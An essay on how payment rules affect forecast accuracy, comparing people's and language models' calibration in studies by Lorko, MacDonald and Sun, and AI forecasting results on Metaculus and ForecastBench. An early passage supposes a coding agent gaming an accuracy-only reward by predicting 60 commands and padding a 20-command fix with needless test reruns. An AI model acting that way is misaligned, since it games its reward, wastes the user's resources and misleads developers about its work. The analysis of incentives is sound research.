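The original researchers concluded that paying for accuracy reduces optimism, and *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) cites the experiment as evidence for this. Lorko and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people paid only for an accurate forecast can predict a long time and then work slowly enough to match it. The people paid only for accuracy were the slowest, though not significantly so. They couldn't see a clock, which would have made it hard to finish at the right moment and might explain why they finished early.

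Earlier results from one of the same researchers were mixed. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, ran two experiments with anagrams and cash prizes. In the first, a prize for accuracy made forecasts more optimistic compared with the actual times, largely because people took longer to finish. The second experiment didn't reproduce this, but a prize for speed led people to predict shorter times and finish sooner.

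MacDonald also asked people what they had been thinking about. Those offered a prize for accuracy more often based their forecast on an average of their past times, while those offered a prize for speed more often dismissed their past times and expected to improve. A reward for success may therefore change which evidence people use, even if they don't intend to exaggerate.

Lorko and colleagues tested whether people slow down on purpose by giving them a timer. Participants had to tick every letter S in five tables filled with the letter S and the number 5. A table counted as finished only when it was correct, so nobody could save time by doing worse work. Some people were paid for accurate forecasts alone, some for speed alone, some for both, and some received a flat fee.

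People paid only for accuracy gave longer forecasts and then stretched out the work to match them. Adding a reward for speed led to shorter forecasts and faster work, with no loss of forecasting accuracy. People paid only for speed worked fastest but underestimated their times. These results are direct evidence that people use the loophole Bacon and colleagues described in theory. They also show why judging a forecast's accuracy requires knowing how fast the work could have been done.

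These effects are on forecasts of time, so their sizes don't carry over to a coding agent's estimate that it has an 80% chance of success. But the agent could use the same loophole if its developers rewarded it only for accurately estimating how many commands a fix would take. It could predict 60 commands, fix the bug in 20 and spend the other 40 rerunning tests.

### What would count as the same incentives

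A person and an AI system have the same incentives if they answer the same questions, the same rule turns their answers into payoffs, and the payoffs matter to both. Researchers can meet the first two conditions by giving the person and the model identical questions and instructions, but the third is much harder to meet for a model.

People can spend $5, and an experimenter can confirm that they value it because they will give up time to earn it. A model offered $5 never receives it, and even if the model chose $5 over $1, it might only be imitating people. Rewards described in prompts have also had little effect on models' average forecasts.

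A reward applied in training changes what a model does, but it works through thousands of scored attempts, while a participant in an experiment may answer ten questions and receive one payment. If the trained model were better calibrated than the participants, the reason could be practice rather than a stronger incentive. A fairer comparison would be with people who had also received scores on thousands of forecasts.

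Dollars can't be converted into training rewards, so it isn't clear what equal stakes for people and AI systems would mean. This matters less under a strictly proper scoring rule, because the best estimate to report is the same whatever the size of the payment or reward. Researchers could still compare how far the rule moves people's and AI systems' estimates toward their actual success rates, as long as they also measured both groups' estimates without the rule.

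### Paid people and unpaid models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same yes-or-no questions. The researchers generated the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so that answering required some reasoning. The models answered 10,000 questions. In January 2025, 588 people recruited online each answered ten questions from a set of 2,000 that the researchers had checked for ambiguity. After each answer, people and models estimated the probability that it was correct.

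The human participants were paid under the lottery rule for one randomly chosen question, and they had to pass a short test on the rule before starting. The table shows the results for the 2,000 shared questions.

| | Correct | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| OpenAI o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
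| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

GPT-4o was right about as often as people were, but it was far more overconfident. But only the first of the three conditions held. The models were asked for the probability that the answer was correct, with no mention of a payment or a scoring rule, so the experiment compares people who were paid for accuracy with models that had no stated incentive.

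It also can't show that payment made people better calibrated, because there was no unpaid group. In Bröder and colleagues' experiments, only the unpaid predictions were accurate. The models were also instructed to reason step by step, explain their answer and list the facts they had used before rating it, whereas people only had to answer. Writing out a case for an answer might itself raise confidence in it.

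The payment was also small. The rule offered a $5 prize, but the paper also describes a $2 base payment plus a bonus of up to $3, so only $3 may have been at stake. Even with a $5 prize, a person who overstated every answer by 4 points would lose less than half a cent on average. If the rule had applied to GPT-4o, its 26 points of overconfidence would have cost about 17 cents. A penalty this small seems unlikely to explain why people did so much better.

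The average overconfidence of 4 points makes people look better calibrated than they were. They were right only 81% of the time when they said they were 100% sure, and 54% of the time when they said 50%. They chose 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, which helped keep the average low. The average also excludes 43 people who, on at least half of their questions, gave confidence ratings below 50%, which make little sense with only two possible answers. With everyone included, average overconfidence was only about 1 point.

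The models used a much narrower range of confidence levels than people did. GPT-4o's confidence typically varied by about 6 points between questions, compared with 20 points for people. When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 points lower, its accuracy was about 26 points lower. For people, the same difference in confidence corresponded to a difference of about 5 points in accuracy. Sun and colleagues interpret the models' pattern as an extreme Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. A simpler explanation is that the models use only the top of the scale, so when GPT-4o reports 85% confidence, its chance of being right is something like 40%.

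If so, the models' numbers could be as informative as people's once rescaled. In a rough calculation, the correlation between confidence and being right was about 0.2 for people and nearly 0.3 for GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' figures come from all 10,000 questions, and because pooling hundreds of people who use the scale differently lowers the correlation for people. But it suggests that people's advantage was mainly in calibration, not discrimination.

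In a second experiment, 1,364 people answered questions from the same set under the same payment rule, and could then revise their answers. Before revising, some saw a model's answer, and others saw both its answer and its stated confidence. Among those who saw both, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Their overconfidence grew from 6 to 15 points. Paying people for accuracy didn't stop them from taking on the model's overconfidence, at least with such a small payment.

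All five models are now well out of date, and some newer ones underrate their work on certain tasks, so the results don't show how people rank against current AI systems.

### Skilled forecasters and current AI systems

Skilled forecasters have long records of scored predictions, unlike people recruited online for a few dollars. The best AI systems now predict world events about as well as skilled forecasters do. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

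| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could still have a true lead of about 6 points, but a lead as large as those of early 2025 is very unlikely.

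The professionals still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. The bot team also consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Combining forecasts can make a large difference. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that some pair of weaker models could match or beat the best single model in 11 of 16 comparisons. A programmer who asks one coding agent for an estimate doesn't get this benefit, so a bot team's record is a poor guide to the accuracy of that estimate.

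The results on ForecastBench are similar. This benchmark collects questions whose answers aren't known yet from prediction markets, forecasting sites and real-world datasets, and scores forecasts as the answers arrive. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the benchmark. Parity meant that the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

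Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further and claims that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. These are usually specialised systems that combine a language model with research tools, and the blog estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. It also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts at the institute thought they were still worse than the best human forecasters on these questions.

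A success estimate is often a conditional forecast. A programmer who asks how likely an agent is to fix a login bug wants to know what will happen if the agent tries. The agent may never get the job, and a low estimate makes that more likely. Matching skilled forecasters on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that AI systems can match them at predicting whether an agent will succeed.

### Prizes for the top places

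Tournament rankings are weaker evidence than average scores, because a prize for coming first can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that each of 20 independent events has a 70% chance of happening. The forecaster with the lowest average Brier score wins the prize, and forecasters who tie for first split it equally. If everyone reports 70% for every event, they all tie and each gets 1% of the prize.

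| One forecaster's report on every event, when the other 99 report 70% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of winning outright |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | none, but a 1% share |
| 80% | 0.22 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 3.5% |

The forecaster who reports 80% wins if at least 16 of the events happen, and the one who reports 100% wins if at least 18 do. Both expect a worse Brier score than an honest forecaster but a larger share of the prize. A prize for the best Brier score isn't strictly proper, even though the Brier score itself is, because a forecaster who narrowly misses first place gets no more than one who finishes last.

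The most profitable report also depends on what the other forecasters report. If everyone else reported 80%, an honest forecaster would win whenever fewer than 15 events happened, and the chance of that is 58%. A top-place prize therefore rewards taking risks that set a forecaster apart from the others, which doesn't always mean making extreme forecasts.

Some experiments on people have given prizes only to the most accurate participants. In one of the earlier memory studies that Bröder and colleagues review, only the six people with the most accurate predictions received extra money. Participants might have made different predictions if each had been paid for their own accuracy.

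The same problem makes it hard to interpret rankings in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems. Telling the Future reports that in August 2026, with the summer tournament still running, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first. The newsletter's author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. With enough entrants, some will reach the top by making bold forecasts that happen to come true. An average over many questions, like Wilson's, is less affected by such luck.

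None of the comparisons described here asked skilled forecasters and an AI system to predict that system's own success under the same payoff rule. The tournaments involve skilled people and recent AI systems, but their questions are about outside events. Sun and colleagues asked about success, but the people and the AI systems each judged only their own answers, and only the people were paid. A skilled forecaster with a log of the coding agent's past fixes might predict its success on the login bug better than the agent could, even if both forecast elections equally well.
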